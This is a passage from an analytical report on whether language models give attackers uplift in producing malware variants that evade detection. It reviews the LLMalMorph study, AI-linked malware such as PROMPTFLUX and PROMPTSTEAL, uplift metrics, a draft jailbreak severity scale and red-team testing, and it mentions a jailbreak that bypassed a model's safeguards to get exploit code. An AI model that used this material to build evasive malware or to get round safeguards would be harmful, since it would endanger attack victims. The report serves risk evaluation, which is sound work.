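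They also compared their variants with those of an existing tool that alters finished programs without a language model. For three of the four programs they tried, the language model's variants had a lower mean detection rate on VirusTotal, by an average of 3.8 points. For the fourth, the rate was slightly higher. The researchers call the improvements marginal. Even a marginal improvement is uncertain, because the existing tool supplied only one variant of each program and was built to evade a particular machine-learning classifier, not the antivirus engines on VirusTotal.

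### Did the variants still work?

A variant that no scanner detects is useless to an attacker if it no longer works. *LLMalMorph* therefore checks whether the variants with lower detection rates still behave like the original, by comparing the requests they make to the operating system while running. A variant passed if it made at least 96% of the original's requests in the same order, with extra requests allowed in between.

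The share of variants that passed ranged from about 20% for Conti to 86% for another ransomware program, and was below half for five of the ten programs. If each program had the same number of variants with lower detection, about 52% of those variants would have passed, or about 38% of all 618. The 38% figure is rough, but it is probably closer than 72.7% to the number an attacker would care about.

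The check is indirect, because a program can make the right requests in the right order and still write the wrong data to a file. Hortea and colleagues used a stricter test, since their programs had to deliver every file intact, but their task was easier. Their model wrote a fairly small program from scratch, while the *LLMalMorph* model had to change parts of existing programs, some with thousands of lines of code, without breaking the rest.

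A variant that passes the *LLMalMorph* check makes nearly all of the original's requests in the same order, so a behavioural detection product that recognises the original by those requests should have nearly the same evidence for detecting the variant. A variant that fails the check may behave differently enough to escape detection, but it may also no longer work. Neither study measured how often rewritten programs evade behavioural detection. The scanning services used in *LLMalMorph* rely mainly on signatures and other static methods, and Hortea and colleagues excluded behavioural detection from their study.

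### How much human work did it take?

Repairing the variants in *LLMalMorph* took 13.67 hours in total, or about 80 seconds per variant. Of that time, 11.7 hours went into variants that then had lower detection rates. The researchers take this as a sign that a small amount of repair work can do much to reduce detection.

The eighty-second average is probably an underestimate for anyone else, because the person doing the repairs was one of the researchers and had experience generating malware to test detectors. The researchers argue that an attacker would need to know only the programming language and Windows, but they didn't time anyone with just those skills. Many of the variants also built on earlier ones, so their repair times cover only the latest change, not a rewrite of the whole program. The repairs only had to make the code compile, and fixing the many variants that compiled but no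 longer behaved like the original would have taken longer.

Hortea and colleagues needed no human repairs because Claude received the error messages and corrected its own code. Some of the difference is probably due to the models. *LLMalMorph* used an older open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That model had 22 billion parameters and was much weaker than Claude Opus 4.6.

The 22-billion-parameter model is nonetheless about 15 times as large as the biggest of the small models that Hortea and colleagues tested. Its results give further reason to doubt their conclusion that attackers still need a leading commercial model, at least for attackers who have an existing program's source code and can fix compilation errors. Hortea and colleagues also tested only one commercial model, so their distances and single signature come from Claude Opus 4.6 writing one program. Another model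 might vary its code more or less, or keep different elements constant.

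## Has malware that uses language models to change itself appeared in real attacks?

Attackers have used both AI-written malware and malware that calls a language model while it runs in real attacks. None of the attacks described below is a confirmed case of malware using a model to rewrite its own code. The best-known attempt, PROMPTFLUX, was still in development when Google found it in June 2025.

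The phrase "AI malware" covers three different kinds of malware. Self-rewriting malware uses a model to change its own code after the attacker has released it. AI-written malware is written by a person with a model's help, and it may have no further contact with the model. AI-branded malware borrows the name or look of an AI product to trick people into opening it, but the program itself can be conventional.

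### PROMPTFLUX was unfinished

The main source on PROMPTFLUX is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs or starts other programs, and it hid behind a decoy installer. Its main feature was a function for getting new versions of its code from Gemini, Google's language model. Google thinks this was probably meant to evade signature-based detection. One version was meant to rewrite the whole program every hour.

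Google says PROMPTFLUX's author wanted to create a "metamorphic script", a term that fits the hourly version. But the author had disabled the self-modification function in the code that Google examined. Google doesn't say whether the function was also disabled in the hourly version, but it classes the whole family as experimental. Other features in the examined code were incomplete, and a built-in limit restricted how often the program could call Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

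Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the activity. It also used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini, so that the model would refuse such requests. Google could not link PROMPTFLUX to a known group, but the file names resembled those that financially motivated criminals use to attract a wide range of victims.

The case is good evidence that somebody wanted self-rewriting malware. But Google reports no test of whether Gemini's rewrites ran correctly or escaped detection, so we can infer little about how well such malware would work.

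### PROMPTSTEAL was real but did not rewrite itself

In the same month, Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using a different program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Ukraine's national cyber response team calls the program LAMEHUG. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

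PROMPTSTEAL collects documents and information about the victim's computer. Most such programs contain the commands they need, but PROMPTSTEAL gets them from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. It runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the attackers.

The model generates commands at runtime, not a new version of PROMPTSTEAL. The wording of the commands might differ from one run to the next, but the file that requests them stays the same, so a signature for that file would still work. Google also found newer samples with added disguises and a different way of contacting the attackers, but it treats these as ordinary continued development and does not attribute them to a model.

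PROMPTFLUX was built to rewrite itself but was not in use, while PROMPTSTEAL was used in attacks but did not have this ability. Google's own summaries blur this difference. The November report opens by saying that attackers are deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations, and its key findings describe the two programs together as tools that generate scripts and disguise their own code. A shorter public summary lists malware that can "change its code on the fly" among the things Google had observed attackers using. A reader could easily conclude from these summaries that attackers were already using self-rewriting malware.

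### What Google and others found in 2026

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added a program called HONESTCUE, and the May edition added CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. The table lists them alongside programs from the November 2025 report.

| Malware | What the model is for | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting the program's own code | Experimental |
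| PROMPTLOCK | Writing ransomware scripts while the program runs | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Writing code that fetches and starts another program | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands that collect documents | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching an infected computer for passwords and keys | Used in attacks |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Writing inactive decoy code before the attack | Used in attacks |

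HONESTCUE comes closest to PROMPTFLUX. A language model writes its second stage each time it runs, so that stage can differ between runs, and Google thinks the design is meant to hinder static detection. The first stage, which requests the code from the model, does not update itself. Google's May report describes HONESTCUE as modifying itself, but the February report, which contains the analysis, says it differs from PROMPTFLUX because it does not. Google found many slightly different samples, apparently all uploaded to VirusTotal by one person, and suspects a single developer or a small group with modest skills.

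CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which Google ties to suspected Russian activity against Ukrainian organisations, are more relevant to present attacks. Each contains large amounts of useless code, apparently written by a model to make the harmful parts harder to spot. For example, LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether daylight saving is in force, and CANFAIL includes model-written comments explaining which blocks are unused. These are real attacks in which a model helped with evasion, but the model was used before the malware ran. Google discusses both programs under polymorphism but doesn't describe either as changing from copy to copy. It also doesn't report how often the decoy code defeated a scanner.

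Other companies have found malware that gives a model a larger role. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco's security research group, Talos, discovered. It queries up to four commercial models about what to do next and takes the action that most of them choose. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency without instructions from an attacker. Talos could not confirm that anyone had used it in an attack, and the publicly distributed version had placeholders instead of access keys for the models. In October, Talos did report an AI-integrated system in real use. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes it as a command-and-control framework, the software attackers use to direct infected machines.

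The main findings of Google's later reports are also about AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case in which attackers' agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass password-theft campaign, all in under six hours. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) covers the November findings. Google had discovered a server on which a group of agents turned newly released software patches into working attacks and launched them with no human involvement.

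Google says such systems currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier. These attackers have so far focused on speed, which is a different goal from changing a program's appearance.

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that attacks with self-rewriting malware are rare, although some may have gone undetected. A program that rewrites itself with a language model must contain either the model or a way to reach one, so an analyst who obtains a single copy can see what it was built to do. Google could do this with PROMPTFLUX even though its self-rewriting function was switched off. A lack of confirmed cases would be much weaker evidence that AI-written malware is rare, because that malware need not contain any sign of a model.

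Attackers also have little reason to accept the drawbacks of runtime generation if they can produce variants beforehand, as APT36 did.

### Why one count found 12 files and another 22,331

Two security companies have tried to count AI malware, and their totals are far apart. The smaller total comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 files with any connection to AI, even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name, and searched for them in records from the company's customers' computers. It found 12 (3%), and Palo Alto Networks products had raised alerts for all of them.

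The files never found on a customer's computer were mostly research demonstrations. Others were samples companies submitted to test their own defences, or conventional malware with AI branding. Many of the demonstrations could not have harmed anyone. Some were set up to attack only the computer they ran on, and some ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody could withdraw the money.

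Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as using a model to rewrite itself. Most belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family that several research teams believe was partly written by a model. The most widespread file, which reached more than 50 organisations, was a fake recipe app that Unit 42 classes as a tampered AI application. Another was included only because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded bait. The 12 therefore include both malware thought to be partly AI-written and malware linked to AI mainly by its packaging or delivery.

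Despite the report's title, its records of customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending in the month when Google found PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. A sample that first appeared after June 2025 would count as never having reached a customer, even if it later did.

The search method is a bigger problem for studying code that changes itself. Unit 42 looked for the exact hashes of the 405 files, so it would miss a program that had rewritten itself unless the same version happened to be among the 405. The method also makes ordinary malware look rare. Most malware files appear on only one computer, so a search for 405 conventional files from public collections might well have found only a few of them among one company's customers. Unit 42 gives no such comparison, so it is hard to say whether 3% is low.

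The detection rate has a similar limitation, because a security company sees only what its products record on its customers' computers. Catching 12 out of 12 known files is a good result, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones got through. Unit 42 goes further and concludes that AI changes how malware is written and not how it runs. That may be true of FunkSec but not of PROMPTSTEAL, which has to contact a model to get its commands.

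FunkSec is also Unit 42's main example of fast variant production. Unit 42 counts seven variants built between 1 and 6 January 2025, though its list of the 12 files includes eight from the family. It thinks this pace suggests that a language model helped. That might be so, but the variants share one codebase, and one programmer could easily make seven builds in six days without a model. The variants are closer to successive drafts than to the separately written programs that Hortea and colleagues generated in the laboratory. Unit 42's products classified all seven as malware.

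Another security company, Arctic Wolf, reported the larger total. It searched several malware repositories for files that appeared between February 2025 and February 2026, using YARA rules designed to detect traces of AI, and found 22,331 matches. Most of these files have no known victim, and Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4%, roughly 300 files, to known attackers or targeted attacks.

The rules mostly detect a style of writing. The rule with the most matches, 30% of the total, detected emoji in scripts. Others detected very long comments or phrases left over from a chatbot's answer. These are reasonable clues because models do write this way, but people use emoji too, and models leave the same traces in harmless scripts as in malicious ones. Arctic Wolf examined 92 of the files by hand, but chose them partly for unusual behaviour, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of the 22,331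 files was AI-written or even malicious.

About 8% of the files (roughly 1,800) contained code for calling a model while running. Any self-rewriting malware in the collection that depends on an online model should be among these files. Arctic Wolf says much of this use was still primitive, such as having the model make up names or write messages.

Arctic Wolf also reports that signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the files at the time of collection. It takes this as a sign that much of the malware was new in structure or actively avoiding detection. But some files may have gone undetected because they were harmless or didn't work. Arctic Wolf found programs that crashed immediately because they relied on a component that did not exist. The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure how often working AI-written malware evades antivirus software. When the company ran a selection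 of the samples in its lab, its own product blocked most of them before they started.

The monthly count jumped from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, then moved between about 1,300 and 2,500 with no clear trend. Arctic Wolf connects the jump with the release of DeepSeek R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, in late January. The series includes no months before the release, so it can't show how common such files were before then. Several of the traces Arctic Wolf looked for are specific to DeepSeek, which makes that model's output easier to find than its competitors'.

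### AI-written malware can look like anyone's work

A count based on style misses any AI-written program that has no telltale style. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes one such program, VoidLink, a large and well-made set of attack tools for Linux with more than 30 add-on modules. Check Point's analysts at first thought a coordinated team had spent months on it.

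They were wrong about both the size of the team and the time it had taken. Internal files that the developer had failed to protect showed that one person had built VoidLink with a commercial AI coding tool. The files contained a plan for three teams to work for 30 weeks, but the developer had a working version in about a week, by which time the code ran to more than 88,000 lines. Check Point Research emphasises that nothing in the malware itself had shown that AI was used. It now advises analysts to assume that AI may have been involved in any malware they examine.

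VoidLink is only one case, and its developer already knew a great deal about security. Check Point calls the program ready for deployment but reports no attack that used it. Still, VoidLink shows that counts like Arctic Wolf's are biased towards careless authors. Such counts easily catch malicious scripts that still contain a chatbot's emoji and comments, but may miss code that a skilled developer has reviewed and cleaned up. Arctic Wolf concludes that the overwhelming majority of AI-assisted malware comes from unknown or lower-skilled attackers, but its method would have produced that result even if skilled attackers used AI just as much.

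### Slopoly was "polymorphic" only in its comments

Slopoly is a clearer case of AI-written malware in a real attack. It is a backdoor, a program that lets attackers keep sending commands to a machine. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* reports that IBM researchers found it in early 2026 on a server that a ransomware group, which IBM calls Hive0163, had broken into. Slopoly gave the group access to the server for more than a week. The Hacker News (2026) covered the discovery in March.

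IBM X-Force is fairly confident that a model wrote Slopoly, given its extensive comments, careful error handling and clearly named variables. One comment describes the program as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", but IBM says it isn't polymorphic because it cannot modify its own code while it runs. That test is stricter than it needs to be, since something else could vary the copies of a polymorphic program before release. IBM also thinks the attackers used a separate tool, which it did not recover, to produce each copy of Slopoly, and that this tool may have given the copies different settings and function names.

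Such changes would leave most of the code unchanged, so one signature could still match all the copies. Slopoly is neither polymorphic in the strict sense nor metamorphic. The tool's output might count as polymorphic under the loosest current usage, but IBM points out that malware builders have long made changes of this kind routinely.

The label probably came from the model, perhaps repeating what the attacker had asked for. IBM says that AI-generated software tends to be labeled as more advanced than it is. Arctic Wolf found the same with a program named deepseek_rootkit. A rootkit hides malware deep inside an operating system, but bugs in this program's code kept its rootkit from working. A count of polymorphic malware based on searching for the word would therefore include some programs that aren't polymorphic.

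It is unclear how much Slopoly helped the attackers. They installed it late in the attack, when they already had several other backdoors on the network, and IBM could not recover the commands they sent through it. IBM thinks the group was probably testing it in a real attack. IBM rates Slopoly as mediocre at best and suspects that a less advanced model wrote it.

IBM is more concerned that easily generated code will make it harder to identify who is behind an attack, a task known as attribution. Analysts often connect attacks because the same distinctive program turns up in each. If a group can have a new backdoor written for every victim and then discard it, analysts lose that link, even if security products detect each backdoor by its behaviour. Arctic Wolf adds that code written by a model has the same traits whether it is for spies or petty criminals, so programs by unrelated attackers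 may also start to look alike.

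## When does a model's output add real capability to an attacker?

Slopoly worked, and a ransomware group used it in a real attack, but the group already had several other backdoors on the same network. The attack might have gone much the same if the model had refused to write it. Proof that a model wrote malware therefore doesn't show how much the model helped the attacker. To measure this, evaluators compare what an attacker achieves with the model to what the same attacker would achieve without it.

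### How to calculate uplift

Evaluators call the improvement uplift. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success over the baseline, which is the chance without the model. If a criminal has a 20% chance of stealing a company's passwords without a model and a 30% chance with its help, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

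An uplift figure means little unless it specifies the attacker, the task and the tools the attacker already has. An experienced malware author might have a 60% chance of success with or without the model, and so gain no uplift. A harder task, such as staying in a company's network for a year, might put both chances near zero. If participants working without the model are also denied tools that real criminals use, the baseline comes out too low and the uplift too high. The most direct way to measure both chances is a trial with human participants, such as the one run by RAND, an American research organisation.

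*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio instead of a difference. It defines "efficacy uplift" as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. For the criminal above, that is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. A ratio can make a small change look large. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the chance of success but adds only a tenth of a percentage point. With that increase, someone who attacks 10,000 companies would break into about 20 of them instead of 10, but it would make little difference to a spy with a single target.

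The same comparison works for money and time. Failed attempts use both, so the fair measure is the average amount spent per success, which is the amount spent on each attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 20% of the time, each success costs $500. A model that cuts the cost of an attempt to $40 but also cuts the success rate to 5% raises the cost of a success to $800. Hortea and colleagues give a price for each working program but none for doing the same job with existing tools, so we can't tell from their figures whether an attacker would save anything.

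### Better attacks or more of them

A model can help an attacker without changing the chance that an attack succeeds. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which improves attackers' skills so that more of them can carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. A novice who can now produce a working password stealer has gained capability, while an expert who goes from writing one a week to five has gained throughput, even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

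APT36 seems to have gained some of both, since AI helped the group with unfamiliar programming languages as well as with its daily output.

Murray and colleagues measure quantity with a second ratio, volume uplift. They multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes, then divide the total with AI by the total without it. If AI raises the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and the attempts each makes per year from 10 to 20, total attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 and the volume uplift is 3. Multiplying this by an efficacy uplift of 1.5 gives 4.5 times as many successful attacks.

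The two sets of terms don't quite match. When a model enables newcomers to attempt an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues count that as capability, but it appears as higher volume in the ratios. A claim that AI "only" increases the volume of attacks may therefore include people who could not have attacked anyone before.

In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That distinction is still useful, but the finding is less reliable now because they tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far behind current models.

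### When does a cheaper step matter?

An attack usually takes several steps, and Murray and colleagues assume that every one of them has to succeed. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With three steps at 90%, 80% and 10%, the attack succeeds 7.2% of the time. A model that raised the 90% step to 100% would increase this only to 8%, while one that raised the 10% step to 20% would double it to 14.4%, even though attackers would still fail at that step four times out of five.

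Rodriguez and colleagues similarly argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce the cost of stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on experts. They call these stages bottlenecks and recommend that evaluators focus on them.

Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat thirteen famous attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Weaponisation, the phase in which attackers build their malicious tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance took 19%, and installing the malware on the victim's system took 3%.

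On these figures, a model that made weaponisation free would cut the cost of an average attack by about a third, and making installation free would barely reduce it. But varying a program's code is only part of weaponisation, and the survey has no separate cost figure for it. The thirteen attacks were also among the most damaging in recent history, and a petty criminal who buys ready-made malware spends much less on building tools.

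The 10% rule is also limited because it measures expense for people who can already do the work. The experts had to imagine an attacker with the median skill of a security specialist at Google. A step that takes such a person an afternoon may add little expense by this measure but still stop a novice completely.

Phishing shows how easily researchers can pick the wrong step. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out that the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, even though a model can write fluent emails cheaply, at any scale and for scammers with little skill, and might get more messages past spam filters. Another count, by the non-profit Anti-Phishing Working Group, rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom,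 a provider of free domain names.

If that explanation is right, scammers had been short of free web addresses rather than good prose. They may not even have wanted good prose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their emails easy to recognise so that only the most gullible people reply. They also accept that attackers might have been slow to adopt the new tools. Their figures are too old to describe phishing now, but they are a reason not to infer a rise in attacks from a model's ability to do one step of an attack.

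### Is producing variants a bottleneck?

There is a good case that evading detection is a bottleneck for attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues list it among the bottlenecks for malware, and say AI might help by generating polymorphic and metamorphic variants. Criminals have also paid others for help with it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the seizure of four domains whose operators sold crypting, which uses software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect, along with related services. Dutch police called crypting an "essential step in deploying malware", The Record reports. Police have an interest in stressing the importance of a service they have just shut down, but criminals probably wouldn't pay for crypting if they found it easy to evade detection themselves.

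The same market is also the best argument for the other side. If an attacker could already buy the service, the uplift from a model is the money and inconvenience it saves. Most malware files were also unique long before language models could help, so a shortage of different-looking files was probably not holding attackers back.

Murray and colleagues modelled a leading state's best hacking unit using polymorphic malware to steal missile and aircraft designs from a large defence contractor. This was one of only two of their nine scenarios in which they estimated that the AI of late 2025 did not improve the chance of success. The expected number of attacks and the damage from each one also fell. These estimates conflict with their description of the scenario, which suggests that AI could give such attackers an even larger advantage by making rapid mutation easier.

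This is weak evidence, because the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different security specialists rather than from human experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. The simulated specialists predicted that AI tools would cause friction for a team that was already so skilled. Part of the fall was also an artefact of how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the average is roughly (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline's best guess is 10 attacks a year, with a range from 0 to 100, the average is about 23. If an estimator keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10.

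The simulated specialists based their estimates on scores from two benchmarks, one of security puzzles and one of flaws in real software. Neither benchmark tested the production of malware variants. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The two answers are easier to reconcile if we distinguish making files different from keeping them undetected. Attackers have had easy ways to make files different for decades. Keeping them undetected is harder and often limits an attack, but a model helps only if its output changes the features defenders look for. The varied programs that Hortea and colleagues generated did not do this, since one signature still covered each set.

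The answer also depends on what else the attacker can get. If police seize a crypting service that a criminal uses, the criminal can do less without the model, so the same model may provide more uplift than before.

In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote that AI could be particularly effective at evasion, but found that existing tests tended to overlook it.

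### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how much a particular jailbreak helps attackers, which is a closely related question. Of its four axes, capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
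|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

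The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a well-known attack, taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

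Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on this axis ends the assessment at CJS-0 (informational). A jailbreak gets this rating if attackers could already do every task it helps with, even if it is public, effortless to use and useful for many tasks.

Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only some of a model's many results work, the attacker has to find the good ones. When that takes an expert, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. But Hortea and colleagues automated the sorting, so after a failure they had to do little more than try again, whereas *LLMalMorph* relied on an experienced researcher for repairs. By Anthropic's reasoning, needing that researcher lowers the gain far more than the same number of failures would if a machine could fix them.

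The scale separates this kind of expertise from skill at prompting, which it counts under ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak that requires great prompting skill but produces expert-level attack code would score high for capability gain and low for ease.

### A baseline that moves

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the capability gain falls to zero because other tools now provide the same capability, even though the model's output hasn't changed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says more generally that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice later. So a finding that a model gave attackers uplift in 2025 is not evidence that the same output would do so now.

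In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic suspended the model for all users, then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

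On those results, the bypass gave an attacker very little that other models didn't already offer. But comparing each new release only with the models already available can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of six successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points over the model before it, each increase looks small, but together they add 30 points. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using a baseline in which attackers get practically no benefit from AI. That baseline can be used to measure how much AI has helped attackers in total, but not how much one more model would add. Evaluators who report uplift need to say which baseline they used.

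Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, also argues that Anthropic's draft has a gap similar to one in CVSS, the established system for scoring software flaws from 0 to 10. Critics of CVSS say it rates a flaw's severity without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what it would expose. For jailbreaks, the missing context is where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's systems than in one that answers customers' questions. Deployment matters less for malware variants, since the attacker uses the code elsewhere.

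The article also questions whether AI companies should maintain a scale that rates their own models, and favors an independent body. It recommends a project that its author helped found, which is a conflict of interest. But the concern is reasonable, because in the June case the company that wanted its model back on sale also tested what other models could do.

### Six questions about a result

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long a model takes to complete a bottleneck step, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and whether it can repeat the step for many targets. These measures, the definition of uplift and the things that can go wrong when a model rewrites malware together give six questions to ask about any claim that a model produces useful variants.

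1. Does the program work? Code that doesn't run is no use to an attacker, however different it looks.
2. Does it still do its job? A rewritten password stealer may start normally and steal nothing.
3. Does it escape the defences that victims use now? A test against last year's signatures doesn't answer this, and neither does a scanner that never watches the program run.
4. For how long? Variants that share a stretch of code can all become useless on the same day, as soon as defenders find one and write a rule for it.
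5. How much expert help did it take? The answer should include the time spent choosing between good and bad output, as well as repairs.
6. Could the same attacker have done it with existing tools, and at what cost?

The last question, whether the model adds anything beyond existing tools, takes as much work as the other five together, because evaluators have to give an existing tool the same task and check whether its output works, does its job, escapes detection, lasts and requires an expert. A study that tests only the model's variants and assumes the older tools would have failed hasn't measured how much capability the model adds.

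### Three invented results

The three results below and all their numbers are invented. An attempt succeeds if the file runs, does what the original program did, and evades a typical victim's security products for seven days. In every case, the same attacker has also tried the task with existing tools.

| | Many variants, one rule | Few variants, expert needed | Reliable variants, novice |
|---|---|---|---|
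| Attacker | Novice | Expert | Novice |
| Variants produced | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Variants that run | 950 | 12 | 48 |
| Also do the original's job | 900 | 8 | 45 |
| Also undetected at first | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Still undetected after seven days | 0 | 3 | 35 |
| Expert time | None | 40 hours | None |
| Success rate with the model | 0% | 15% | 70% |
| Success rate with existing tools | 5% | 15%, in 50 hours | 5% |
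| Uplift | −5 points | 0 points | 65 points |

Nine hundred of the thousand variants work perfectly, but one rule already in use catches them all. A novice who relied on them would do worse than with the old tools. One who noticed the problem could go back to those tools, so zero is probably a fairer figure than −5. If defenders hadn't written the rule until the third day, the variants would still have failed the seven-day test, but a thief who needed only an hour would have had enough time.

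The model saves the expert ten hours but doesn't raise the success rate. Each success takes about 13 hours instead of 17, so an expert with a fixed amount of time could produce 25% more of them. This is throughput uplift, which is most useful to a group whose experts are already too busy. A novice would gain nothing from the same model, because producing usable variants still takes 40 hours of an expert's work.

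Twenty attempts are also too few to establish that the success rate hasn't changed. Three successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. An evaluator could report that the test found no uplift, but could not conclude that the model provides none.

The novice in the last column gets the clearest uplift, with a success rate 14 times the baseline, but this may overstate the benefit. The 35 surviving variants may have so much in common that one new rule catches them all on the eighth day, which would make them closer to one success than to 35. The baseline may also be too low. If the same novice could reach 65% by paying for an existing service, the uplift falls to 5 points, even though the model's output is the same.

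An uplift of 65 points applies to only one step of the attack. Suppose the novice must also get the victim to open the file, which works 10% of the time, and then turn the stolen data into money, which works half the time. The chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.25% to 3.5%, a gain of just over three points. If the novice sends files to 10,000 people and the model keeps producing equally good variants, the novice would make money from about 350 victims instead of 25. Whether a gain of that size should delay a model's release depends on the threshold its developer has set.

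## How do red teams test for it, and what have they found?

AI companies test their models' hacking skills before release, often with help from outside testers such as Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job, in which Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulated attacks, using the model due for release and at least one other model for comparison.

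A tester working to that deadline of two or three days could find out whether security products detect a malware variant now, but not whether they would still miss it a week later.

None of the red-team tests described below isolates a model's ability to produce malware variants. The closest is Irregular's evasion test, on which OpenAI's recent models have scored between 51% and 56%.

### Deciding what to test

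A red team first has to decide which attack it is worried about. One of Irregular's scenarios, for example, tests whether a model can help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a database. That description specifies who the attacker is, what access they start with and what counts as success, all of which are missing from the question "Can the model write polymorphic malware?" A testable version might be whether a model enables a criminal who can't program to keep a password stealer undetected on home computers for a week.

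The choice of attacker determines how much testers may help the model. If the attacker is a novice, testers shouldn't repair faulty code, and a variant that needs repairs counts as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the report on abilities and safety tests published with the model, describes a stricter rule. Security experts supervised the model for safety while it attacked a browser and an operating system, and they checked the results, but OpenAI didn't let them suggest ideas or steer the model's research. The results therefore show what the model can do alone, and an expert working with it might achieve more.

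Testers also need a baseline. Irregular usually compares one model with another, which doesn't show uplift over a mutation engine or a crypting service. Two models could get the same score whether both are far better than a mutation engine or both are worse.

Red teams also need permission from the model's developer to reduce any safeguards, and from the owner of every system the model might attack. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it settles such matters with outside testers, including the scope of a test, internet access, the handling of passwords and keys, and the conditions for stopping.

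### Keeping the test contained

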